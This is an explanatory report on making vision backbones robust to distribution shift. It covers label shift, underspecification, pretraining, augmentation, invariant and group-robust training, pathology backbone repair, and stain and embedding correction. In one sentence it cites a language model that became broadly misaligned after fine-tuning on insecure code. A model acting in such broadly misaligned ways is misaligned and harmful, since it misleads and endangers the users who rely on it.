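Glass made up 10% of the town's rubbish before New Year and 30% afterwards. For these frequencies D_Y is 0.216, so if the embeddings have the same distribution in both periods, the two error rates must add up to at least 2.3%. A direct count raises this minimum to 20%, because the head labels the same share of items as glass in both periods. If that share is 10%, the head could make no errors before New Year, but afterwards it would miss at least 20 of the 30 glass items in every 100. For any other share, the two error rates also add up to at least 20%.

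Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with three collections of digits whose class frequencies differ. They trained a network's features so that a second network could not tell which collection a digit came from. Accuracy on the target collection rose in the first few rounds of training and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source collection kept improving. The collections also differ in appearance, so the experiment does not isolate class frequencies as the cause. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a related finding that the best joint error is much higher with features trained this way than with features from an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50.

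These results count against only some kinds of stability. If a backbone gives a bottle the same embedding in the depot and in a kitchen, the overall distribution of embeddings will still change when more of the photographs show bottles, as it should. Forcing the overall distributions to match causes problems when the contents differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that do this while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed" in such cases. The town's backbone should make the embeddings of glass match across the two places, and do the same for paper, while letting the overall distribution reflect how much of each there is.

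### Models that look the same until the data change

Even a careful test on ordinary data may not show how a model will behave elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, although the models can behave differently in use. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* distinguishes this problem from better-known ones, such as badly curated data. Even after developers have dealt with those other problems, behaviour in use can vary from one training run to the next.

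A theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows how this happens in a simple case. They consider a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with the logistic loss, on data that vary in only some directions, and assume that the loss has a minimum. The trained weights are then

w = w_data + w_start,

where w_data depends only on the training data. The other part, w_start, is whatever the initial weights contained in the directions in which the training data never vary.

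Suppose the town's head uses two features, t for how much an object looks like glass and d for darkness, and all the training photographs were taken in daylight, with d = 0. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of (t, 0), so the weight on d keeps its initial value. Suppose two heads both learn a weight of 2 on t, but their weights on d started at 0 and −1.5. They give identical scores to every daytime photograph, so no test on daytime photographs could distinguish them. For a bottle at night with t = 0.5 and d = 1, the first head gives a score of 1.0 and classifies it as glass, while the second gives −0.5 and classifies it as not glass.

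Pretraining can help here because it replaces an arbitrary starting point with an informed one. By the same theorem, it makes no difference in directions where the training data do vary. If the photographs come from both the depot and kitchens, the data determine the weight on lighting, whatever the starting point.

### What pretraining can and cannot fix

Large networks are not linear, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for them. They fitted a line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured how far the accuracy of 55 pretrained models on shifted data exceeded that line (their effective robustness). On ImageNet Sketch, some pretrained models were far above the line. On ImageNetV2, the best was only 1.80 percentage points above it, although the largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion images with text.

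In other studies, CLIP models have done better than this on natural shifts, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested models after full fine-tuning on ImageNet, which can reduce robustness.

They explain the difference by distinguishing two causes of failure. A model fails to extrapolate when its input contains something its training data did not, such as night photographs after training only on daytime ones. Bias can make a model fail even when the input contains nothing new, as it did when the town's head learned to rely on the depot's lighting.

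To separate these causes, they altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on the results.

| Change | Anything new in the test images? | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Half the training images have a tint that matches their class, and test tints are random | No | Close to zero |
| Common classes become rare and rare ones common | No | Close to zero |
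| Test images have random tints, and training images have none | Yes | Substantial |
| Test images are upside down | Yes | Substantial |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also divided the natural test sets into images that looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs and images that did not. On Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar images. This comparison is less reliable than the first, because only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions looked familiar. On ImageNetV2, pretraining helped with neither group. They suggest that ImageNetV2 may contain harder photographs, which would be a third cause of failure besides novelty and bias.

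In their experiment with hair colour, they removed the bias from the training data. In the CelebA photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. They then made a set of 64 images, pairing each photograph of a woman with a copy in which they had recoloured her hair. The same CLIP model fine-tuned on this set was accurate and robust. Although the set included no men, the model performed better on them than models trained from scratch on such sets. By the same logic, the town's developers might gain more from photographing a few dozen objects in both the depot and a kitchen than from collecting thousands of depot photographs.

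### Evidence that complicates the rule

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the claim about bias. It explains that fine-tuning updates cannot separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it in the data, so the resulting model can reproduce an incidental property on inputs quite unlike those it was fine-tuned on. The paper cites a language model that was fine-tuned on insecure computer code and became broadly misaligned, even on questions about history or personal advice.

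*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on image questions built around 124 misleading correlations, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Extensive pretraining had evidently not removed the problem. But fine-tuning on artificial examples of some correlations also helped with correlations not included in those examples, though it somewhat reduced overall performance. Developers may therefore not have to find and correct every bias.

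The pathology results suggest that a frozen backbone can limit the effect of bias. When Grisi and colleagues trained linear heads on data that associated hospital with diagnosis, the heads lost much less accuracy on some backbones than on others. This is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns only the starting weights, and a frozen backbone also determines which features a head can use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that averaging a fine-tuned model with the original can also help against bias, because the original was not trained on the biased data.

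Pretraining also does not always help with extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which does not. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not have this weakness.

Li and colleagues found a larger failure with noisy digits. On clean digits, a linear head on CLIP's ResNet-50 did as well as a network trained from scratch, but at the mildest of ten noise levels it fell more than 40 percentage points behind. They suspect that this kind of noise was rare in CLIP's training data. The results on rotated digits support this explanation. Rotation is more common in photographs, and the pretrained models did only slightly worse under mild rotation and much better under strong rotation. A developer who expects pretraining to help should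 therefore ask whether the pretraining data included anything like the expected shift.

### Mild and strong shifts

A shift needs to be specified by its severity as well as its name. In their experiments with noisy digits, Li and colleagues also used small convolutional networks to compare several training methods meant to improve robustness. The table shows accuracy for two of these methods, CAD and Mixup, averaged over each method's three best models at noise level 4.

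| Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

CAD is slightly ahead at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6, so a test that stopped at level 4 would have ranked higher the method that does worse on noisier images.

Robustness to a strong shift does not guarantee robustness to a mild one either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled the noise levels in between. But when Li and colleagues added very dark, grainy versions of ordinary photographs to the training data, the networks did worse on slightly dark photographs, and even on ordinary ones, than networks trained without the dark versions. If the town's developers add only midnight photographs to their daytime collection, they should check that the app still works at dusk.

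### What a claim of robustness should report

- The tasks and types of head, and whether the developers froze or fine-tuned the backbone.
- The shifts, each at several severities, and any change in class frequencies.
- The error rates on ordinary and shifted data for every pair of task and shift, with the worst pair identified.
- The combinations of class and source that were rare or absent in the head's training data, with separate results for each.
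- The variation between training runs that did equally well on ordinary data.
- Whether the pretraining data contained similar shifts, as far as anyone knows.

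## Which training methods make a backbone's predictions more stable?

A backbone's developers can try to make its predictions more stable by collecting more varied training data, training on altered images, comparing data from different places, or briefly retraining the finished network. These methods protect against different changes. For example, training on dimmed photographs may help the town's app in a dark kitchen without stopping its head from associating the depot's lighting with glass.

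### More varied pretraining data

Training a network on images of bottles in kitchens, shops and drawings, rather than only in a catalogue, should leave fewer photographs that are unlike its training data. The variety of CLIP's training images may explain why it lost much less accuracy on natural shifts than earlier ImageNet classifiers. But CLIP was also trained on captions instead of labels and with a different loss, and either could have contributed.

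*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested these explanations separately. The study recovered the original captions for part of ImageNet and used CLIP's method to train networks on the captioned images. Their effective robustness was no higher than that of networks trained on the same photographs with labels. The study attributes CLIP's advantage mainly to the variety of its training images, with little or no contribution from the captions or the loss.

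That conclusion concerns natural shifts, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints. For corruptions, the training method seems to matter more. DINOv2 made fewer errors on ImageNet-C than SigLIP 2, even though it learned from 142 million images without text and SigLIP 2 learned from billions of images with text.

DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, 12 times as many as DINOv2, and did better on every shifted test set in its developers' comparison. But DINOv3 also has a larger network, with about 7 billion parameters instead of 1.1 billion, and a new term in its training loss, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the data.

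In pathology, too, it is hard to tell which factors make backbones more robust. Filiot and colleagues attribute the robustness of recent large backbones to more diverse training slides. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents its backbone as a remedy for earlier trade-offs between performance, robustness and computing requirements. On Filiot and colleagues' leaderboard, its average robustness index is 0.928, compared with 0.850 for the original Atlas.

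But Midnight-12k, trained on about 12,000 slides, averaged 0.759 on that leaderboard, almost the same as UNI2-h, which was trained on more than 350,000 and averaged 0.757. Midnight-12k may have scored well partly because its slides came from TCGA, a public cancer archive that also supplied some of the test images. On Camelyon, whose images came from other hospitals, UNI2-h scored 0.544 and Midnight-12k scored 0.478. Grisi and colleagues call for systematic research on alternative pretraining objectives, so they evidently don't expect data alone to solve the problem.

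The main objection to relying on data is that its benefits are easy to lose. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on small datasets, the models with the most pretraining data lost the most robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found in experiments that varied pretraining did little to correct a bias in an application's own training data.

### Training on altered copies

In data augmentation, developers alter a training photograph, for example by darkening it, and keep its label. Consistency training adds a penalty for giving the original and the altered copy different answers. Let p be the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes for image x, and p′ those for its altered copy x′. One common form of the loss is

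L = −ln p_y + β · JS(p, p′),

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and β sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average, m = (p + p′)/2:

JS(p, p′) = ½ Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ_k p′_k ln(p′_k / m_k).

Suppose a head that distinguishes only glass from other rubbish gives a bottle a 90% probability of being glass in a clear photograph and 60% in a darkened copy. The average is 75%, and the penalty is 0.063. The penalty would be zero if both probabilities were 90%, but also if both were 10%, which would make the model consistently wrong. The label term pushes both predictions towards the correct answer, glass.

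Backbone developers can apply the same idea without labels by penalising differences between embeddings:

L = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)).

A backbone trained on this loss alone can minimize it by giving every image the same embedding, which would be useless. Self-supervised methods therefore match altered views and also include some way to prevent this collapse.

DINOv2's training randomly recolours and blurs some of the crops whose outputs the network has to match, whereas CLIP's original training only cropped images. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found that DINOv2's embeddings moved less than CLIP's when brightness or contrast changed. But DINOv2's embeddings moved more than CLIP's under defocus blur, even though its training had included another kind of blur, so training on one kind of damage may not protect against a similar one.

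Augmentation also has to suit the task. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned detection and segmentation networks with an augmentation method called PRIME, which reduced the share of performance lost to corruption. But they warn that naively using methods designed for classification can lower performance on these tasks. Changing the architecture may sometimes help more, as it did with their small Swin.

The deeper objection is that the developers of a shared backbone must decide, for every application at once, which changes to the input should not affect its predictions. Training on recoloured photographs makes a backbone's predictions less sensitive to colour, which would suit an app that names fruit but not one that judges ripeness.

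Adversarial training is an extreme form of augmentation that searches for the most damaging small change to each image. In the form that Yamada and Otani describe, it minimises the average of max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all changes δ no larger than a limit ε. Among four ResNet-50s with ε between 0.1 and 5, those trained against stronger attacks did worse both on clean ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-C. This is plausibly because attacks can easily disturb some details that are useful for recognising ordinary photographs, so the network learns to rely on them less. An application that faces poor lighting but no attackers would lose accuracy on ordinary photographs and might gain nothing in return.

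### Learning across environments

Some misleading details, such as the depot's lighting, are hard to remove by altering photographs, because developers may not know that the head relies on them. Developers can use several methods to look for such details by comparing data from different environments, for example different places or months.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a backbone whose best head is the same in every environment. If R_e(g ∘ f) is the average loss in environment e with head g on backbone f, the objective is

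minimise Σ_e R_e(g ∘ f), subject to R_e(g ∘ f) ≤ R_e(h ∘ f) for every head h and environment e.

This constraint is hard to enforce directly. The usual approximation multiplies the model's scores s by a number a and penalises any environment in which the loss would fall if a moved away from 1:

Σ_e [R_e(s) + λ (dR_e(a·s)/da)²], with the derivative taken at a = 1.

In the town's data, t was the feature that measures how much an object looks like glass. Suppose that in March, 90% of the glass photographs come from the depot and 90% of the others come from kitchens, while in April both figures are 70%. Half the photographs show glass in each month. If the backbone encodes the lighting, the best estimate of the log-odds of glass is

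- 2t + 2.2 at the depot and 2t − 2.2 in a kitchen in March
- 2t + 0.8 at the depot and 2t − 0.8 in a kitchen in April.

No single head is best in both months. If the backbone drops the lighting, the best estimate is 2t in both months, which satisfies the constraint.

The method fails if the developers divide the same data differently. Suppose they use only the March photographs and treat the depot and the kitchens as the two environments. A head that adds 2.2 at the depot and subtracts 2.2 in kitchens is then the best head in both, so it satisfies the constraint even though it uses the lighting. Dropping the lighting would violate the constraint, because the best head would be 2t + 2.2 at the depot and 2t − 2.2 in kitchens. Invariant risk minimisation therefore requires environments between which the misleading relation changes, and developers who don't know what that relation is may struggle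 to choose them.

Group distributionally robust optimisation requires more information but makes its aim more explicit. Developers divide the training data into groups and minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over θ the largest R_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and R_g for the average loss in group g. In practice, training keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it multiplies q_g by exp(ηR_g), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model to reduce Σ_g q_g R_g. If η is 0.1 and two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.1, the harder group's weight grows by about 9% relative to the other's at each step.

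For the town, the groups could be the four combinations of class and place. The head that uses lighting gets only 46% right in each of the two rare groups (bottles in kitchens, and other rubbish at the depot). Group optimisation would reduce the weight on lighting to zero, and the head would then get 84% right in every group.

The method needs group labels, and it can fail when a large network fits every training photograph. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so weighting the groups differently has little effect. Developers have to limit how closely the network fits the data, for example by penalising large network weights or stopping training early.

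Stable learning needs neither environments nor group labels. It gives each training photograph a weight w_i, chosen to make the backbone's features as uncorrelated as possible:

minimise over w: Σ_{j<k} Cov_w(z_j, z_k)², with w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = n.

Here z_j and z_k are two features, Cov_w is their covariance after weighting, and n is the number of photographs. The head then trains on the weighted loss Σ_i w_i L_i. Versions for neural networks also transform the features so that the weights can remove relations that ordinary covariance doesn't measure.

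This helps when the head uses lighting only as a substitute for a correlated feature such as shape, because lighting no longer predicts shape once the two are uncorrelated. It would not solve the problem at the depot, where lighting gives information about the class that t does not. Weights that depend only on the features leave the probability of glass unchanged for any given t and lighting, so the best log-odds are still 2t + 2.2 under one lighting condition and 2t − 2.2 under the other.

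To remove the bias by weighting, the developers would have to base the weights on each photograph's class and place. Of 100 photographs, 45 show bottles at the depot, 5 show bottles in kitchens, 5 show other rubbish at the depot and 45 show other rubbish in kitchens. Giving the 10 photographs from the rare combinations a weight of 5 and the other 90 a weight of 5/9 gives all four groups the same total weight. But the effective number of photographs, (Σw_i)² / Σw_i², falls from 100 to 36, and the resulting head depends heavily on those 10 photographs.

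### The difficulty of beating ordinary training

Papers that introduced methods for learning across environments usually reported gains over ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on all the data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many of these methods, including invariant risk minimisation and group robust optimisation, on seven image collections, each with several domains. Every method used the same kind of network and had the same opportunity for tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When carefully tuned, ordinary training matched the best results then available.

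The comparison is less discouraging for a developer who knows which groups are at risk. It tested performance in domains absent from training, and treated each whole domain as a group for group optimisation. The town's developers could instead define groups by combinations of class and place that already occur in their data, such as bottles in kitchens. They should still compare any special method with ordinary training on a small balanced set, which worked well in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment with hair colour.

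These methods are also hard to use for shared backbones because they usually optimise one task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that in pathology they generally also need labels for the site of each image. Recent pathology research still compares environments, but often uses pairs of images that show the same tissue under different conditions. ScanGen, an early method of this kind, used 323 lung-cancer specimens that a laboratory had scanned on six machines. It trained a small network between a frozen backbone and a head that predicted one mutation. Because the protection was in that small network, other applications couldn't get it by adopting the backbone alone.

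### Repairing a finished backbone

Pretraining a new backbone is expensive, so several groups have instead tried to repair existing ones. Liu and colleagues start with a finished backbone f and train a copy of it, f′, with two terms. The robustness term draws an altered image towards its original:

L₁ = −average of cos(f′(x), f′(P(x, k))),

where P(x, k) is the image after an alteration of strength k, which training samples afresh in each pass through the data. The utility term keeps the original image near its old embedding:

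L₂ = −average of cos(f(x), f′(x)).

Training minimises L₁ + λL₂. If the repaired backbone kept the embedding of every original image unchanged, training could reduce the loss only by moving the embeddings of the altered images. In practice, the original images' embeddings also move a little.

Liu and colleagues repaired CLIP ViT-L/14 with 20,000 unlabelled images from ImageNet's training set and JPEG compression as the default alteration. The table shows how different values of λ affect DivergenceRadius (how far the embeddings of an image's altered versions spread) and ordinary accuracy without a trained head.

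| | Average DivergenceRadius | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| λ = 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |
| λ = 1 (default) | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |

With the default setting, the radius fell by a little over a quarter and accuracy by 0.4 points. The benefit to an application is probably small. Compression had lowered the original CLIP's accuracy by 3.3 points. If that loss shrinks in proportion to the radius, it would fall to about 2.4 points. After subtracting the 0.4 points lost to the repair itself, accuracy on compressed images would rise from 65.1% to about 65.6%. This is an estimate because Liu and colleagues measured the repaired model's accuracy on ordinary images, not compressed ones. They tested the repair on only one backbone and did not report whether it helps with blur or frost.

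The utility term may let applications keep their old heads, but it doesn't guarantee this. An image's old and new embeddings can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and still be 0.14 apart on the unit sphere, which is more than the decision margin of 0.10 in the earlier milk carton example. A company that switched to the repaired backbone without retraining its heads would still have to check for changed answers.

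### A repair for pathology backbones

Filiot and colleagues (July 2026) applied one fine-tuning recipe to ten pathology backbones. The average robustness index on PathoROB rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every backbone improved. Phikon-v2 gained the most, rising from 0.47 to 0.81. Its predecessor, Phikon, improved less and remained weak. On Camelyon, Phikon's index rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, which means its embeddings still reflected the hospital more than the tissue.

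For Phikon-v2, Filiot and colleagues also grouped the Camelyon patches automatically by the similarity of their embeddings. They then scored how well the groups matched the hospitals and the diagnoses, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The repair lowered agreement with the hospitals from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with the diagnoses from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five Camelyon hospitals had contributed images to the repair, so the improvement did not come from memorising their stains or scanners. Filiot and colleagues do not say the same of the other hospitals in PathoROB.

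Most scores on other tasks also improved:

- On HEST, which tests whether embeddings can predict gene activity, the average correlation rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and nine of the ten backbones improved.
- On 63 slide-level tasks from Patho-Bench, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten improved.
- On THUNDER, which adds up a backbone's ranks on six kinds of task, the average total fell from 62 to 49, where lower is better. Eight backbones improved, one was unchanged and H0-mini did slightly worse.

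These gains are smaller than the 43% improvement in overall performance reported in the paper's abstract. That figure comes from rankings among 20 models, half of them repaired versions, where a small rise in score can move a model past several others with similar scores. The paper's claim of no trade-off also holds better for total scores than for individual tasks. For example, UNI2-h's THUNDER total rose, but its score with a linear head fell from 86.3 to 85.5. Calibration got worse for five of the ten backbones.

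In a second experiment, Filiot and colleagues tested where in the network the repair takes effect. They used 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, and measured how well H-Optimus-0's features could match a patch to the same tissue from another scanner. The repair raised the matching score at the last layer from 0.91 to 0.99 out of 1, and the repaired network reached a given level of matching about eight layers earlier than the original.

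They conclude that correcting only the final embeddings would not remove all of the scanner's effect. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because good matching in earlier layers does not show that a correction at the end would fail. Their plots suggest that changing the scanner shifts the final embeddings by a nearly constant amount, which a simple correction might partly undo.

All four authors work for Waiv, which releases two of the repaired backbones, Phaet (based on Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (based on Midnight-12k). According to Waiv's Hugging Face page, Mascaret is free only for non-commercial academic research, and companies have to arrange a licence. Waiv therefore has a financial interest in the results. It also tested the repaired models itself, although it used public benchmarks and their official code. The paper does not disclose the loss or the training images, so another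 laboratory cannot repeat the repair.

### Do other groups find the same effect?

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* comes closest to an independent test. It shows that another group could get similar results with SPECTRA, a method the paper fully describes and publishes code for. The paper does not test Phaet or Mascaret, and nobody outside Waiv appears to have published a test of either.

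SPECTRA learns from PLISM, a public collection in which researchers cut thin neighbouring slices from samples of 46 types of human tissue, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines. Each training step takes 900 locations in the tissue and two combinations of stain and scanner. For a patch i under one combination, the network has to pick out the same location among all 900 patches under the other. Leaving out an optional weighting of similar tissues, the loss is

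L_i = −ln [exp(c_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_ij / τ)],

where c_ij is the cosine between patch i under the first combination and patch j under the second, and τ is 0.07. Small extra networks, which the developers discard after training, convert the backbone's outputs into the vectors that this loss compares.

Suppose the correct patch has a cosine of 0.9 and the other 899 have cosines of 0.5. The network gives the correct patch a probability of only 25%, because the 899 smaller terms add up. If the others have cosines of 0.3, the probability rises to 85%. Training therefore moves embeddings of the same tissue closer together and embeddings of different tissue further apart. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so recognising either doesn't help to choose among them. A backbone that produced the same embedding for every patch would do no better than guessing. This is how SPECTRA avoids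 the collapse that Liu and colleagues prevent with their utility term.

The two pathology studies repaired five of the same backbones. The table compares their average robustness index on PathoROB and average correlation on HEST.

| Backbone | Index before | Index, Waiv | Index, SPECTRA | HEST before | HEST, Waiv | HEST, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
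| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.424 |

The close agreement makes it more likely that Waiv's improvements are real. SPECTRA's results also suggest that a repair can take little compute, since the additional weights it trained were less than 5% of the size of each backbone and the best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 training steps. A third group, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, also trained small sets of added weights in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting features.

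SPECTRA's improvement on PathoROB is somewhat overstated because its developers used that benchmark to decide when to stop training. Its gains on other benchmarks are more independent evidence. The average score on 38 slide-level classification tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038 for each of the seven repaired backbones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SPECTRA also reduced the damage from adversarial attacks on most THUNDER datasets, although it includes no adversarial training. Waiv's repair had a similar side effect, especially for Virchow2, whose average loss under attack fell from 31.1 points to 7.7.

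SPECTRA also made some results worse. It increased the average calibration error for four of the seven backbones. On TCGA-uniform, a dataset with 32 classes of tissue, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Cancer types in TCGA are closely linked to hospitals, so the original backbones may have scored well partly by recognising the hospital. If so, the lower scores would better reflect how well the backbones recognise tissue. But SPECTRA may also have removed useful information about the tissue. It treats neighbouring slices as equivalent even though they do not contain exactly the same cells, which could teach a backbone to ignore small but real differences. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

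Averages may also hide patches that the repair did not help. Grisi and colleagues' margin scores each patch separately, so it could show whether the weakest patches had improved too.

Unlike the method of Liu and colleagues, SPECTRA has no term that keeps the old embeddings in place. Developers who adopt a backbone repaired with SPECTRA should therefore expect to retrain their application's head and to check the application's accuracy and calibration on their own task before deploying it.

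## What can an application do when it does not control its backbone?

Most teams that use a backbone can't repair it. They may lack the images or the computing power, or they may receive only embeddings from another company's service. The town's developers could still correct a photograph before it reaches DINOv2, correct the embedding it produces, adjust the head while residents use the app, or let the app decline to answer. They also have to decide what to do when Meta releases a new version.

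### Correcting the image

Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. Stain normalisation recolours a digital slide so that it looks as if a chosen reference laboratory had stained it.

Reinhard's method does this for each colour channel separately. If a slide's values v in one channel have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference slide's have mean μ_ref and standard deviation σ_ref, the new value is

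v′ = μ_ref + σ_ref (v − μ) / σ.

Macenko's method models the stains. If light of intensity I₀ enters the tissue and I comes out, the optical density is o = −log₁₀(I / I₀). A layer that lets through half the light has a density of 0.30. Two such layers let through a quarter and have a density of 0.60, so densities add. Each pixel's density in the three colours is therefore

o = c_H v_H + c_E v_E,

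where v_H and v_E are the colours of the two stains and c_H and c_E are the amounts of each at that pixel. The method estimates the two colours from the slide's own pixels, keeps the amounts, and substitutes the reference laboratory's colours.

A slide may look bluer because the laboratory stained it for longer or because it contains a tumour dense with nuclei, and Reinhard's method removes the difference in either case. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also warns that normalisation may suppress colour that matters for diagnosis, and adds that these methods don't explicitly address differences between scanners in optics, resolution or compression.

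Recent results are mostly disappointing. In *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network on one batch of slides and tested it on a second batch, prepared at a different time from the same blocks of tissue. The network failed on the second batch even after stain normalisation, and differences between patients can't explain this because the tissue was the same.

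Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, tested linear heads on frozen backbones with tissue from institutions absent from the heads' training data. Macenko normalisation made the results marginally better or slightly worse. In a second experiment, all the normal tissue in the training set came from one hospital and all the tumours from another, and the test set reversed this. Without normalisation, the AUC (the probability that a head ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one) fell almost to zero, which means the heads were ranking patches by hospital. Normalisation helped more here, raising the AUC, but did not solve the problem.

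Stain normalisation changes the features a backbone produces. *Staining normalization in histopathology* compared eight methods by their effect on the features that UNI-2, a pathology backbone, produces for colon tissue. In a two-dimensional plot of those features, slides clustered tightly after normalisation with Macenko's method or with methods based on CycleGAN, an image-translation network, but stayed scattered with two other kinds of method. The study rates tight clustering as better, but clustering alone can't show whether diagnoses would improve.

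### Correcting the embedding

Batch correction works on the numbers that come out of the backbone. ComBat, a widely used method, began as a way to combine gene measurements from different laboratories. As *Harmonizing CT scanner acquisition variability in an anthropomorphic phantom* explains, it models the value of one feature for sample j on scanner i as

y_ij = α + β · X_ij + γ_i + δ_i ε_ij.

Here α is the overall average, X_ij describes known biology such as the diagnosis, and ε_ij is random variation. The scanner adds γ_i and stretches the variation by δ_i. After estimating these terms, ComBat removes the scanner's part:

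y′_ij = α + β · X_ij + (y_ij − α − β · X_ij − γ_i) / δ_i.

Nobody knows a new patient's diagnosis, so the correction often has to leave it out. Suppose a feature averages 2 in tumours and 0 in normal tissue, and Hospital A's scanner adds 1 to every value. Tumours make up 80% of A's patches and 20% of Hospital B's. The averages are then 0.8 × 2 + 1 = 2.6 at A and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 at B. A correction that makes the two averages equal removes a difference of 2.2, of which the scanner caused only 1. Tumours at A scored 1 higher than tumours at B before the correction and score 1.2 lower after it. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* describes separating technical from biological variation as a continuing challenge and completely removing the technical part as rarely feasible.

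Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to patch embeddings from frozen pathology backbones before combining the embeddings for each slide. The table shows its effect on CONCH, with accuracy averaged over increasingly strong associations between hospital and diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Simpler combination, before and after ComBat | Transformer combination, before and after ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 88.4 → 86.7 | 87.5 → 86.7 |
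| Breast-cancer metastases | 79.1 → 81.1 | 66.2 → 74.0 |
| Breast cancer type | 88.8 → 84.8 | 90.5 → 86.1 |
| Lung cancer type | 83.8 → 83.4 | 81.4 → 80.1 |
| Average | 85.0 → 84.0 | 81.4 → 81.7 |

The largest gain came where the uncorrected system performed worst. Elsewhere, ComBat probably removed some information about the diagnosis along with the differences between hospitals, as in the example of the two scanners.

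Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026), in *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, report a much better result. They studied immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies colour one chosen protein. UNI and Virchow2, the backbones they used, had learned mainly from ordinary haematoxylin and eosin slides. They compared methods that need no labels across 12 combinations of backbone and transfer between hospitals. Their own method of correcting the image, FIX, did best among the image corrections. Among the feature corrections, the best was plain standardisation,

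z′_k = (z_k − μ_k) / σ_k,

which gives each feature k the same mean and spread. Using both raised macro-F1 by 0.181 over no correction.

Standardisation also beat CORAL, which matches the relations between features as well. CORAL's estimates may have been too noisy. For an embedding of 768 numbers, standardisation estimates 1,536 quantities for each hospital, while a full covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries.

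How much these corrections help probably depends on the task. Lee and colleagues used backbones on a kind of stain that was rare in their pretraining data, so there was much to correct. Carretero and colleagues trained heads on data that linked hospital with diagnosis, so correcting for the hospital could easily remove information about the disease. In PathoROB's tests, according to BIFOLD, corrections applied after pretraining substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. BIFOLD does not report what percentage of the loss the corrections recovered.

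A team can also train a correction. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, puts a small adapter between the frozen backbone and the head. A second classifier tries to identify the hospital from the adapter's output, and the adapter learns to minimise

L_diagnosis − λ L_hospital,

so it is rewarded when the hospital classifier fails. Zhang reports that this made hospitals much harder to identify and kept or improved diagnostic accuracy. But when Zhang, Wu and colleagues used the same approach on many backbones, it generally made results at new institutions worse. Unequal class frequencies, which can make matched embeddings harmful, could explain a failure of this kind.

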